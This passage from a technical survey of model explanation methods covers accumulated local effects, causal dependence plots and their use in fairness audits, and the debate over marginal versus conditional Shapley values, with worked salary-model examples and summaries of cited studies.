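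ALE averages only over cases with similar x₂. If the correlation is −0.9, cases with low x₂ tend to have high x₁, which makes their slopes steeper. The ALE curve then has a slope of 0.86 at x₂ = 40 and 0.14 at x₂ = 60. If the correlation is +0.9, the two slopes swap. The curve bends even though the prediction for every case is a straight line in x₂, and its shape depends on the population even though the model is the same. Grömping argues that ALE therefore mixes the influence of x₁ into the slopes, just as marginal plots mix it into the predictions, and concludes that only partial dependence is conceptually convincing.

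Apley had anticipated the objection and defended ALE with the model f = x₁x₂, where both features are standard normal with correlation ρ. The partial dependence of x₁ is zero everywhere. The local effect of x₁ is x₂, which averages ρx₁ among cases with that value of x₁, so the centred ALE curve is ρ(x₁² − 1)/2. (Apley's 2016 draft omits the division by 2.) If ρ is large and positive, raising x₁ raises the prediction for most cases with positive x₁ and lowers it for most cases with negative x₁. The U-shaped ALE curve shows this pattern, which the flat partial dependence line misses. Apley nevertheless thought the dispute had little practical importance, because nobody should interpret single-feature curves on their own when interactions are strong.

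Grömping is right that an ALE curve depends on the population as well as the model. This is a drawback for an auditor who wants to know the model's function, but not for one who wants to know how the model responds to small changes in existing cases. It also limits how much of the curve can be interpreted at once. Christoph Molnar, in his textbook chapter *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)*, warns against interpreting the curve across intervals when features are strongly correlated, because each interval contains different cases.

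Grömping's formula shows how large the error can be. With a correlation of −0.9, the ALE curve rises by 6.8 between x₂ = 40 and x₂ = 50. Changing x₂ from 40 to 50 raises the prediction by 8.6 for a typical case at 40, where x₁ averages 13.6, but by only 5 for a typical case at 50, where x₁ averages 10. The curve's rise matches neither because it adds up the slopes of different cases between 40 and 50.

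As an alternative, Grömping proposes a stratified partial dependence plot, which divides the cases into groups by the correlated feature and draws a separate curve for each group, covering only the values that occur in it. In data on 392 cars, engine displacement and horsepower had a correlation of 0.90. The fuel economy predicted by a random forest fell steeply with displacement among the least powerful cars and hardly at all among the most powerful. The plot limits extrapolation and shows the interaction between the two features, but the analyst has to choose the feature that defines the groups.

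### Intervals and uncertainty

Using more intervals lets the curve show more detail, but it also leaves fewer cases in each interval, and with only a handful per average the curve becomes jagged. Quantile intervals can also be very unequal in length. For a skewed feature such as income, the top interval may stretch from a high salary to an enormous one. Moving a case from one edge of that interval to the other then requires the kind of extrapolation that ALE was meant to avoid.

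A categorical feature has no intervals, so the analyst first has to put its categories in order, and the choice of order affects the curve. If there is no natural order, Molnar suggests placing categories next to each other when their cases have similar values of the other features.

*Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) separates the error of a plot into parts. Some of it comes from the model, which may be biased or may change if refitted to new data. The rest comes from estimating the plot on a limited number of cases and, for ALE, from using intervals of finite width. In simulations, ALE was particularly sensitive to sample size. This makes sense because with 1,000 cases and 50 intervals, each average uses only 20 cases, whereas every point on a partial dependence curve uses all 1,000.

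Heiß and colleagues also examined whether to compute these plots on training or held-out data, which practitioners disagree about. In theory, held-out data are cleaner because the model was not fitted to them. In the simulations, using training data added negligible bias, and the larger sample usually mattered more. Averaging over the models from cross-validation also reduced the error, especially for models that overfit.

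Apley's original software drew no confidence intervals. The usual way to add them is the bootstrap, which recalculates the curve on many random samples drawn from the data with replacement. But each sample has slightly different quantiles, so the curves are calculated over different intervals and can't be combined. Okoli (2024), in *Statistical inference using machine learning and classical techniques*, describes two software packages that solve this by setting the intervals once from the full dataset and keeping them for every sample.

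Resampling only the data leaves the model unchanged, so the confidence intervals do not reflect how much the model itself might vary. For small datasets, which here can mean anything under about 2,000 rows, Okoli also bootstraps the model.

Gkolemis and colleagues tried to choose better intervals with a method called RHALE, published in 2023, which widens an interval for as long as the local effects inside it stay roughly constant. This lets the averages use more cases where the effect is steady and keeps the intervals short where it changes quickly.

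### Measuring importance with ALE

The variance of an ALE curve's height over the data also gives a simple measure of the feature's importance. In the salary model, the variance is 1 for parental income, because the curve is −P, and 9 × 5 = 45 for school funding. Like the corresponding measure for partial dependence, it can miss features that act mainly through interactions.

Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, extended the measure to include interactions. Their method takes one difference from each interval, joins these into a curve, and repeats this until it has used every difference, rather than averaging the differences within each interval. The importance is the variance across all the curves. Without interactions, the curves are identical and the result equals the simpler measure. Zhu and Apley call it a "total effect", meaning a feature's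 own effect plus its interactions. It excludes any effect that passes through other features.

The result depends on which differences the method joins. It can sort them by size, so that the smallest differences in each interval form one curve and the largest form another. This exaggerates the importance when predictions are noisy, as they often are in tree models. The preferred version joins differences from cases with similar values of the other features.

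Zhu and Apley tested this version on 10,000 simulated cases with four features. The first three contributed equally on their own, the first two also interacted, and the fourth had no effect. The second and third had a correlation of 0.9. The table compares the results with permutation importance, which measures how much a model's error grows when the analyst shuffles one feature's values. The two measures have different scales, so only the rankings are comparable.

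| Feature | ALE: neural network | ALE: boosted trees | ALE: random forest | Permutation: neural network | Permutation: boosted trees | Permutation: random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.63 | 1.65 | 1.69 | 2.31 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| Second | 1.63 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2.32 | 2.04 | 1.87 |
| Third | 1.14 | 1.17 | 1.24 | 1.58 | 1.77 | 2.01 |
| Fourth | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

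All three models explained about 97% of the variance in cross-validation. The ALE measure ranked the first two features above the third in every model. Permutation importance did so for the neural network and the boosted trees, but ranked the third feature above the second for the random forest, which extrapolated worst.

In a neural network predicting hourly bicycle rentals, the working-day feature had an importance of only 0.09 on its own but 0.56 with interactions included, the second highest of ten features. The increase came from its interaction with the hour of the day, because the rush-hour peaks disappear on days off. The calculation took about three seconds per feature.

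These results depend on what Zhu and Apley count as importance. They want a feature's score in an additive model to depend only on its own term, even if another feature largely cancels it out. If f = x₁ + x₂ and the two features have a correlation close to −1, the prediction hardly varies, but both features get a high score. This is reasonable if someone may later change the features separately, but less helpful for explaining why the model's current predictions differ.

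### When unusual inputs matter

Because ALE avoids extrapolation, it can also miss strange behaviour outside the data. Molnar gives the example of a model that predicts x₁ + x₂, except that it always predicts 2 when x₁ is above 0.7 and x₂ is below 0.3. The training data contain no such cases. The partial dependence curves have steep jumps, while the ALE curves are straight lines. Molnar considers the straight lines the better description in most situations, because the odd region has no effect on predictions for realistic cases.

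However, the model may later be used on cases that were absent from its training data. Suppose a government gave every school the same funding regardless of parental income. Children of rich parents at modestly funded schools are rare in the current data but would become common, and the salary model's predictions for them would matter. Someone trying to manipulate a model may also deliberately look for unusual inputs.

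Partial dependence is a crude way to investigate such inputs, because it averages them with ordinary ones and gives impossible combinations the same weight as rare ones. Individual curves are more informative. In Molnar's example, only the curves for cases with x₂ below 0.3 would jump at x₁ = 0.7, which shows where the odd region is. If the analyst knows roughly how the population will change, Molnar recommends computing the ALE plot on simulated data that reflect the change. For everyday use, he advises drawing both partial dependence and ALE plots when features are correlated. If they agree, the partial dependence plot is easier to interpret, and if they differ, he prefers ALE.

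## Letting the other features respond: causal dependence plots

In the salary model, partial dependence and accumulated local effects (ALE) plots both show a slope of −1 for parental income because they hold school funding fixed while income changes. A causal dependence plot (CDP) lets funding change in response to income, and the slope becomes 5. To make a CDP, the analyst supplies a causal model of the features, sets one feature, recalculates the features that depend on it, and plots the resulting predictions.

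### Two questions about one feature

Loftus, Bynum and colleagues, in *Model-agnostic explanations and their limitations*, distinguish what a model does with a feature from how the model depends on it. Regression coefficients and partial dependence plots address the first. The second also involves how the features depend on one another in the real world.

Confusing the two questions can be costly. Loftus and colleagues warn of bad regulatory decisions, misallocated resources and, in science, spurious hypotheses.

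### From a causal model to a curve

The method starts from a structural causal model of the features, which consists of a graph, an equation for each feature and a distribution for the noise. The analyst adds the prediction as one more variable, draws an arrow to it from every feature that f uses, and makes f its structural equation. The result is called the explanatory causal model. The prediction has no noise term, because the same inputs always give the same output.

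The analyst also needs an explanatory dataset, meaning the cases whose curves the plot will show. These can be the training data, other recorded cases, or cases simulated from the causal model. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Infer each case's noise terms from its recorded values.
2. Set the studied feature to a grid value.
3. Recalculate the feature's descendants, which are the features it affects directly or through others. Use the case's own noise terms, and leave all other features alone.
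4. Query the model on the new feature values.
5. Repeat for every case and grid value, connect each case's predictions into a curve, and average the curves.

The first four steps follow Pearl's recipe for counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. The recipe is usually called abduction–action–prediction (Karimi, 2026, *Position*). Abduction infers the noise, action sets the feature, and prediction recalculates everything that follows from it.

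The three graduates from the partial dependence example have recorded (P, F) values of (1, 2), (0, 1) and (−1, −3). Since F = 2P + U, each graduate's noise U is F − 2P.

| | Noise U | P set to −1 | P set to 0 | P set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First graduate | 0 | −5 | 0 | 5 |
| Second graduate | 1 | −2 | 3 | 8 |
| Third graduate | −1 | −8 | −3 | 2 |
| Average | 0 | −5 | 0 | 5 |

For example, if the second graduate's parents had an income of 1, school funding would be 2 × 1 + 1 = 3 and the prediction would be 3 × 3 − 1 = 8. The partial dependence averages for the same people were 1, 0 and −1. Each curve still passes through the graduate's actual prediction (5, 3 or −8), because recalculating the features at the recorded income does not change them.

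If the analyst drew new noise at random instead of inferring it, the average curve over a large population would be the same here, since U is independent of P. But the individual curves would no longer correspond to people in the data. Subtraction recovers the noise exactly only when the equation adds it to the other terms. In other cases, several noise values may fit the record, and the analyst has to work with a distribution over them.

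School funding has no descendants among the features, so setting it leaves parental income, P, at its recorded value. The curves are therefore 3f − P, where f is the funding the analyst sets, and their slope is 3. Partial dependence gives the same result.

The horizontal axis can show the size of an intervention instead of the feature's value. For instance, a plot might show what happens when every family's income rises by θ. In the salary model, the average prediction would rise by 5θ. The causal model can also describe a future population, such as one in which a reform has weakened the influence of income on funding.

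### Four plots and their questions

Loftus and colleagues define four main plots, which differ in how they treat the studied feature's descendants.

- A total dependence plot lets all the descendants respond. It answers the question "What would the model predict if someone changed this feature and the consequences followed?"
- A natural direct dependence plot sets the feature and then returns every descendant to its recorded value. It shows how the prediction would change if only this input changed.
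- A natural indirect dependence plot calculates the descendants as if the feature had changed, but gives the model the feature's recorded value. It shows how much the prediction would change through other features alone.
- A partially controlled dependence plot sets the feature and also fixes some other features at constants that the analyst chooses. It answers questions such as "How would predictions vary with parental income if every school had the same funding?"

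For the three graduates, the average curves are 5p for total dependence, −p for direct dependence and 6p for indirect dependence. With funding fixed at 1 for everyone, the partially controlled curve is 3 − p.

"Natural" means that each case keeps its own values for the features held fixed, whereas a controlled plot uses the same constants for all cases. The difference between two points on the controlled curve is what Pearl calls the controlled direct effect. *Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2026) defines it as the expected outcome with the feature at one value minus the expected outcome at another, with the mediator set to m in both. In the salary model, this effect is −1 per unit of income for any m. If the prediction were P × F, the effect would be m per unit of income, so it would be 0 with funding fixed at 0 and 2 with funding fixed at 2.

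When there are several mediators, the analyst can fix some and let the others respond. The curve then shows the effect along the paths that don't pass through a fixed mediator. This effect includes more paths than the direct effect and fewer than the total effect.

In an earlier draft, Loftus and colleagues used a simulation to show how the plots work together. The feature X was standard normal, the mediator was M = X³/2 + noise, and the outcome was M² − X²/2 + noise. They fitted one model with the correct form and one ordinary linear regression. On average, the true total effect follows x⁶/4 − x²/2, but the total dependence plot for the regression looked cubic. Comparing its direct and indirect plots showed that the cubic shape came through M. The regression is linear in M, and M depends on the cube of X. The partially controlled plot showed that the regression also lacked the −X²/2 term.

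As in a partial dependence plot, an average can hide opposite effects, so Loftus and colleagues recommend also showing the individual counterfactual curves. Their software does this by default.

### Partial dependence is direct dependence

The natural direct dependence plot is the same as a partial dependence plot with its individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. Loftus and colleagues prove this by following one case through both procedures.

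Setting the studied feature to v may change its descendants, but the direct plot resets them to their recorded values. The other features don't change. The model therefore receives the case's recorded row with v in place of the studied feature, which is the same input used to compute the ICE curve at v. Since the two plots have the same individual curves, they also have the same average.

The second step undoes whatever the first step did to the descendants, so a partial dependence plot shows a direct effect on the prediction under any causal graph. Loftus and colleagues therefore overstate one criticism when they write that holding the other features constant implicitly assumes they are independent of the studied one. Their own theorem shows that the direct effect needs no such assumption. Only a reader who interprets the curve as the total effect has to assume that the studied feature doesn't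 affect the others.

In 2018, Louis Anthony Cox noticed the link between partial dependence and natural direct effects. The theorem shows that the link is exact if both plots use the same data and grid. If the analyst treats the noise as uncertain, the direct curves can vary randomly, and the ICE curve is their expected value.

The theorem applies to the prediction and not necessarily to the outcome. A partial dependence slope of −1 correctly describes the salary model even if parental income has no direct effect on anyone's actual salary.

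### A model with curves

The original salary example of Loftus and colleagues has curved equations:

- P is uniform between 0 and 1.5.
- F = 2P³ + noise.
- S = F − P² + noise, where S is the graduate's average starting salary.

Both noise terms are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2. Suppose first that the prediction is exactly F − P². Setting P to p makes funding 2p³ on average, so the total dependence is 2p³ − p². For the direct curve, funding keeps its recorded values, which average 1.69, so the curve is 1.69 − p². For the indirect curve, the model receives the recorded incomes, whose squares average 0.75, so the curve is 2p³ − 0.75.

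| P set to | Total | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.69 | −0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.44 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 1.25 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | −0.56 | 6 |

The direct curve falls throughout. The total curve dips very slightly at first, because p² outweighs 2p³ when p is small, and then rises steeply.

Loftus and colleagues fitted two models to data from these equations. One was a linear regression, whose total dependence plot was curved even though its partial dependence plot has to be a straight line. With unlimited data, the regression would be approximately 0.10 + 0.80F − 0.68P. Replacing F with 2p³ gives a total dependence of 0.10 + 1.60p³ − 0.68p. The curve comes from how funding depends on income, so it can't be found by inspecting the regression formula alone.

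The other model was a random forest. Its direct dependence curve sloped upward with parental income, although the true direct effect slopes downward. This is probably because income and funding are so closely related in the training data that a tree can split on income where it should have split on funding. Some of funding's positive effect then appears to belong to income. The partial dependence plot still describes the forest correctly, but someone who used it to learn how income directly affects salary would get the direction wrong.

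The forest's total dependence was closer to the truth. When income changes and funding follows, the resulting cases resemble those in the training data, where the forest predicts well. The direct plot combines high incomes with poorly funded schools and low incomes with well-funded ones, so the forest has to extrapolate. A total dependence plot for school funding has the same problem, because changing funding leaves parental income unchanged and produces the same unusual combinations.

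Loftus and colleagues also drew an ALE plot and a plot based on SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the features. Both looked like the partial dependence plot and rose less than the total dependence plot. This is unsurprising for ALE, which measures direct effects, as partial dependence does. Anyone who relied on these three plots would probably conclude that parental income had little effect on the predictions, especially at incomes below 1.

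A variant of the plot can help detect a model like this forest. The forest's residuals, the differences between actual and predicted outcomes, showed no trend when plotted against either feature. Loftus and colleagues then added the true salary equation to the causal model and drew a total dependence plot of the residuals. This plot showed that the forest had learned the wrong relationship, while the same plot for a model with the correct causal form showed no trend. Two models can thus be almost equally accurate on recorded cases but respond differently to interventions. The test requires an equation for the real outcome, which the other plots don't need and an analyst rarely has outside a simulation.

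### Signalling proteins

In one experiment, holding the other features fixed reversed the apparent direction of a feature's effect. The experiment used measurements of proteins and phospholipids in human cells that Karen Sachs and colleagues published in 2005. A causal graph was available from earlier research on how these molecules affect one another, but Loftus and colleagues had to choose the direction of one arrow, between two phospholipids, to avoid a cycle.

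A neural network was trained to predict the level of the protein p44/42 from the other molecules, including PKA, an enzyme that affects several of the others. The partial dependence, ALE and SHAP plots all showed an overall decrease in the prediction as PKA increased, while the total dependence plot showed an increase.

A biologist who raised PKA in a cell would not normally hold all the other molecules at their previous levels. If the graph and its equations are right, the total dependence plot is therefore the better guide to what the network would predict after such an experiment. A researcher who looked only at the other three plots might form the opposite hypothesis. The comparison doesn't establish that PKA raises p44/42, because all the curves describe only the network's predictions. Loftus and colleagues present it as a lesson in interpretation, not a biological finding.

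### Variables the model never receives

A causal dependence plot can also show how predictions depend on a variable z that is not an input to the model. The explanatory causal model must include z and its effects on the inputs. Loftus and colleagues define a new function, f_drop(x, z) = f(x), which takes z as an extra input and ignores it, and then apply the usual algorithm to this function. Changing z changes some of the real inputs, and these change the prediction, which they call a "causal bridge".

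Partial dependence cannot do this, because the direct effect of an unused variable is zero and its curve is flat. Loftus and colleagues point out that SHAP also shows zero when the model doesn't take the variable as an input. *FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem with a feature that was available to the model. The feature influenced the outcome only through a second feature, and SHAP gave it low importance although changing it would have had a large effect. The paper's method estimates effects on the real outcome, whereas a causal dependence plot shows effects on the prediction.

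The bridge matters most for fairness audits, because developers often leave out attributes such as race and gender. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) discusses "fairness through unawareness", a definition of fairness that any model satisfies if it does not explicitly use a protected attribute. The definition's weakness is that apparently neutral features can encode a protected attribute, which *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) calls "proxy discrimination".

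Suppose the owner of the salary model removes parental income to make the model fairer. If 3F − P correctly describes average salaries, the best prediction from funding alone is 2.6F. The new model's partial dependence plot for parental income is flat. But one more unit of income still raises funding by 2, so the total dependence has a slope of 2 × 2.6 = 5.2, up from 5. Removing the feature slightly increases the advantage of children with rich parents, because the old model's direct effect of −1 offset part of the indirect effect.

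Hansen and Loftus (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Auditing*, describe a similar problem in hiring. They simulated 2,000 job seekers whose work experience increased with age, at a rate that depended on gender. Experience raised the chance of an interview. Age also affected that chance directly, raising it for one gender and lowering it for the other. One of their models used only experience as an input, so its partial dependence on age or gender would be zero by definition, even though both attributes influence its predictions through experience.

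The simulation also included a selection problem that a causal dependence plot doesn't automatically solve. In one gender group, 23% applied for the job, compared with 63% in the other, and the training data contained only applicants. The partial dependence curve for experience differed between a model fitted to applicants and one fitted to the whole population. An auditor drawing any of these plots from applicants' records would need to consider how those people came to be in the data.

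The owner of an audited model may care only about accuracy and have no reason to study causes. Loftus and colleagues suggest that a regulator could supply the causal model and query the owner's model as a black box. The law may also determine which causal paths matter. Under the EU rule quoted by Loftus and colleagues, indirect discrimination occurs when a practice puts people of a racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. A plot cannot determine which criteria are legitimate, but if the regulator accepts experience as one, a partially controlled plot can hold it fixed and let the other features respond. Any remaining dependence on the protected attribute then needs a separate justification.

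Some audits distinguish direct from indirect influence without structural equations. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) presents Condor, a method for auditing systems that rank people. It tests whether the ranking is statistically related to a protected attribute, and then whether that relationship remains after accounting for the legitimate features. In the Adult census data, the tests indicated that race had a direct influence, while most of the protected attributes in the study showed no influence. Running these tests is easier than specifying a full causal model, but they don't show what would happen to a person's prediction if the attribute and its consequences changed.

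Hansen and Loftus note that researchers disagree about whether social categories such as race and gender can be treated as causal variables. It is easy to imagine changing parental income, but much less clear what it would mean to change someone's race while holding fixed everything that doesn't result from it. The auditor has to settle this when drawing the graph, because the answer determines which features count as descendants.

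### How much causal knowledge is needed

Causal dependence plots rest on assumptions that may be hard to justify. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that any causal claim depends on substantive assumptions about confounders, model class and measurement, and that these are often hard to meet for deep learning models with many inputs. If a model has hundreds of features, an analyst can hardly write a credible equation for each one.

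Loftus and colleagues accept that a full causal model can be a strong assumption, but their main reply is that any causal explanation requires causal assumptions. A ministry that wants to know how predictions would respond to higher family incomes has to assume something about school funding, even if only that it stays fixed. Writing the assumption as an equation at least lets others dispute it.

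They also argue that partial knowledge is often enough. To draw the curve for one feature, the analyst needs to know only how that feature affects its descendants, since all other features keep their recorded values. In the salary model, the plot for parental income requires the equation for funding. The plot for funding requires only the knowledge that funding doesn't affect parental income. Sometimes the relationship is known from how the features are defined. For example, if a model uses both x and x², the causal model can make x² follow x even when nobody knows how either relates to the remaining features. If several graphs are plausible, the analyst can draw the range of curves they produce.

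Loftus and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that a mismatch between the causal model and reality is not a special weakness of their method, because the dataset behind a partial dependence plot may not represent the population of interest either. But an analyst can often check a dataset by collecting more cases, whereas different causal models can fit the same observations equally well. Unlike a direct dependence plot, a total dependence plot carries this extra risk.

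Karimi argues that the true causal model is both necessary and sufficient for accurate and complete answers to the main questions in explainable AI. But for questions about how a model turns inputs into outputs, the relevant causal system is the model itself, which an auditor can query directly. Loftus and colleagues are more modest in their earlier draft, allowing the analyst to treat causal models as tools without deciding whether a "true" one exists. A scientist could then draw the plot under a hypothetical graph to see what the prediction model would imply if that graph were correct.

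## Dividing one prediction among features: Shapley values and the absent features

The plots in the previous sections show how a prediction changes as one feature varies. The person in the running example, whose predicted salary is 5 when the average is 0, might instead ask how much of that difference comes from parental income and how much from school funding. Shapley values give each feature a share of the difference between one prediction and the average prediction.

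### Revealing features one at a time

Suppose an analyst knows nothing about this person and so expects the average prediction, 0. The analyst then learns the person's features one at a time and updates the expected prediction after each, reaching 5 after learning both. Each feature is assigned the change in the expected prediction when the analyst learns it. This change can depend on what the analyst already knew, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order of learning the features.

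Let v(S) be the expected prediction when the analyst knows only the features in the set S, which game theorists call a coalition. With d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order. With only two features there are two orders, and the formula for parental income becomes

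φ_P = ½ [v(P) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(P, F) − v(F)].

The number of coalitions doubles with each extra feature, so a model with 20 features has more than a million. Analysts therefore usually sample some of the orders at random or use a regression that gives the same answer. For decision trees, the TreeSHAP algorithm uses their structure to calculate the values quickly.

Lloyd Shapley devised the formula in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. It is the only rule with all four of these properties:

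- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(all features) − v(∅).
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition get equal shares.
- Null player: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Linearity: if v is a weighted sum of two games, each share is the same weighted sum of the shares in those games.

Sarpong and Commey outline a short proof. It starts with a game that pays 1 if every member of some group is present and 0 otherwise. Anyone outside the group adds nothing, so gets zero. The members are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency they split the 1 equally. Any game with v(∅) = 0 is a weighted sum of such games in exactly one way, so linearity determines all its shares.

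### SHAP and its missing ingredient

Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko had already used Shapley values to explain individual predictions. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) made this approach popular by introducing SHAP, short for "Shapley additive explanations". Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods, including LIME, explain a prediction as a constant plus one number per feature. They argued that among explanations of this form, only Shapley values have three desirable properties: the constant and the features' numbers add up to the prediction, absent features get zero, and a feature's number never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before to every coalition.

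In *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) found an error in this argument. Lundberg and Lee had dropped symmetry as redundant, but a rule that always reveals the features in one fixed order also has the three properties. If f = x₁x₂x₃, all three inputs are 1 and each is almost always 0 in the data, this rule gives nearly all the credit to whichever feature comes last, whereas Shapley values give each feature a third.

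Adding symmetry back repairs the theorem. The larger problem is that the theorem assumes v is known. A model with two inputs can't make a prediction from only one, so someone has to decide how to fill in the other. Sundararajan and Najmi list several ways to do this that give very different shares, and conclude that the uniqueness result is meaningless as a reason to prefer any one of them.

Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) as the average prediction under the conditional distribution, that is, among cases that share the known values. To simplify the calculation, they assumed that the features were independent, which replaces the conditional distribution with the marginal one. Their software therefore computed something different from their definition when features were correlated.

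Researchers still disagree about which version is standard. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) describes the marginal version as dominant and notes that the most common software uses it. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which appeared in the same month, describes the conditional version as standard.

### Two divisions of the same prediction

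The choice changes the results of the salary example considerably. The table shows the value of each coalition for the person with P = 1 and F = 2.

| Known features | v with marginal filling | v with conditional filling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| P = 1 | 3 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 3 × 2 − 1 = 5 |
| F = 2 | 3 × 2 − 0 = 6 | 3 × 2 − 0.8 = 5.2 |
| P = 1 and F = 2 | 5 | 5 |

The marginal Shapley values are

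- φ_P = ½ (−1 − 0) + ½ (5 − 6) = −1
- φ_F = ½ (6 − 0) + ½ (5 − (−1)) = 6.

The conditional Shapley values are

- φ_P = ½ (5 − 0) + ½ (5 − 5.2) = 2.4
- φ_F = ½ (5.2 − 0) + ½ (5 − 5) = 2.6.

Both pairs add up to 5, but parental income counts against this person in the first and in their favour in the second.

In a linear model, a feature's marginal share is its coefficient times its distance from the mean, here −1 × 1 and 3 × 2, regardless of the order in which the features are revealed. With conditional filling, the order matters a lot, because the first feature revealed is also credited with what it indicates about the other. If the analyst learns parental income first, the expected prediction rises to 5, because rich parents suggest a well-funded school, and learning the funding then adds nothing. If the analyst learns the funding first, funding gets 5.2 and income gets −0.2.

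### The case for marginal values

Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal distribution, which Lundberg and Lee used as an approximation, was the right choice all along. In causal terms, an algorithm's inputs cause its output, and setting some of them leaves the rest with their usual joint distribution:

E[output | do(inputs in S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

The right-hand side is the marginal v(S), which requires no causal graph of the features. It preserves any correlations among the features in X_rest, because the analyst fills them all in from the same row of data.

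Their main example is a model that returns its first input, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they are always equal. For a case where both are 1, the coalition values are:

| Known features | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The prediction is 0.5 above average. The marginal method attributes all of this difference to x₁, while the conditional method attributes 0.25 to each feature, although the model never uses x₂.

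This does not violate the null-player property, because the property concerns v, not f. Under conditional filling, learning x₂ changes the expected prediction, so x₂ is not a null player in the game. Sundararajan and Najmi had already made the same point and found the effect in real data. They trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes in 442 patients. The model used only three of the ten available features, but the conditional method gave non-zero shares to the other seven.

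Conditional values are also hard to estimate. A simple approach averages the predictions for people in the data who match the known values, but with continuous features usually nobody else matches exactly. Any one feature then identifies the person, so the first feature revealed gets the whole gap, and averaging over orders gives every feature the same share. In the salary example, each share would be 2.5. Sundararajan and Najmi showed that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would make all ten shares identical. Averaging over people with similar values avoids this, but the shares then depend on how similar the values have to be.

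Sundararajan and Najmi prefer to give absent features the values they have in a chosen reference case. An explanation for a rejected loan applicant could use a reference case of the same age, so that age gets no share and the explanation focuses on things the applicant can change. Averaging these shares over reference cases drawn at random from the data gives the marginal Shapley values.

*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) raises a further objection. With two features, each order of revealing them corresponds to a causal assumption. Revealing P first treats income as the cause of funding and gives the shares 5 and 0. Revealing F first treats funding as the cause of income and gives −0.2 and 5.2. The conditional values, 2.4 and 2.6, are the averages of these shares, even though at most one of the two assumptions can be true. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional approach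 treats correlation as causation and is fundamentally flawed.

That is a good reason not to read 2.4 as the effect of parental income. It is a weaker reason not to read 2.4 as a measure of information, because funding is evidence about income whichever one causes the other.

### The case for conditional values

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) take this second view in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. They say v(S) should be the best guess at the prediction when only the features in S are known, and the conditional average is the guess with the smallest expected squared error. If someone knows only that a graduate's parents are one standard deviation richer than average, the best guess at the prediction is 5. The marginal value of −1 is a poor guess because it ignores that richer parents tend to live near better-funded schools.

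Aas and colleagues estimated the conditional distribution either by fitting a normal distribution to the features or by giving more weight to training cases close to the person in question. Weighting worked well when few features were known, and the normal distribution worked well when many were, so they also combined the two. In one simulation with ten skewed features, the best combination had an average error of 0.20, compared with 1.18 for the marginal approximation in SHAP.

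They also explained a model that predicted mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank transactions. To make the results easier to read, they added up the shares within 12 groups of correlated features. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most under the conditional method lowered it most under the marginal method. The main reason a bank gave this customer for the prediction would therefore depend on which method it used.

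In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue against marginal filling, which combines one person's known features with another person's remaining ones. When features are correlated, many of these combinations are unrealistic, and the model has to extrapolate. Frye and colleagues call this a "garbage-in-garbage-out problem".

They tested the consequences on simulated data with 20 features, each a noisy reading of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In 1% of cases, the first five features were readings of the opposite value, which made these cases outliers. A tree-based detector identified every outlier, so a good explanation should give the five largest shares to those five features. The marginal method failed to do this for a quarter of the explanations at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest, while the conditional method made far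 fewer errors. The marginal method failed because splicing features from a 0 case and a 1 case creates a new outlier, so it kept comparing the real outlier with artificial ones.

In another experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They trained it further to reduce its dependence on the input for sex. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of people, but its overall marginal share for sex fell to zero. The conditional shares of the two networks were similar. A company could use the same method to make a discriminatory model look fair without changing many of its decisions.

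In a third experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a random forest to predict whether people had taken LSD, based on their use of ten other drugs. They also trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 possible sets of these features and calculated how much accuracy each feature added on average. The results agreed with the conditional Shapley values of the original forest, averaged over the data. When a model is accurate, conditional values therefore reflect how useful each feature is for predicting the outcome, even if the model could have obtained the same information from other features.

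Estimating the conditional distribution remains the main practical obstacle. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* uses large models pretrained on tabular data for this task. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) develops statistical inference for a conditional measure of a feature's overall importance, because existing software for such measures provides no confidence intervals with established guarantees.

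### When equally good models get different shares

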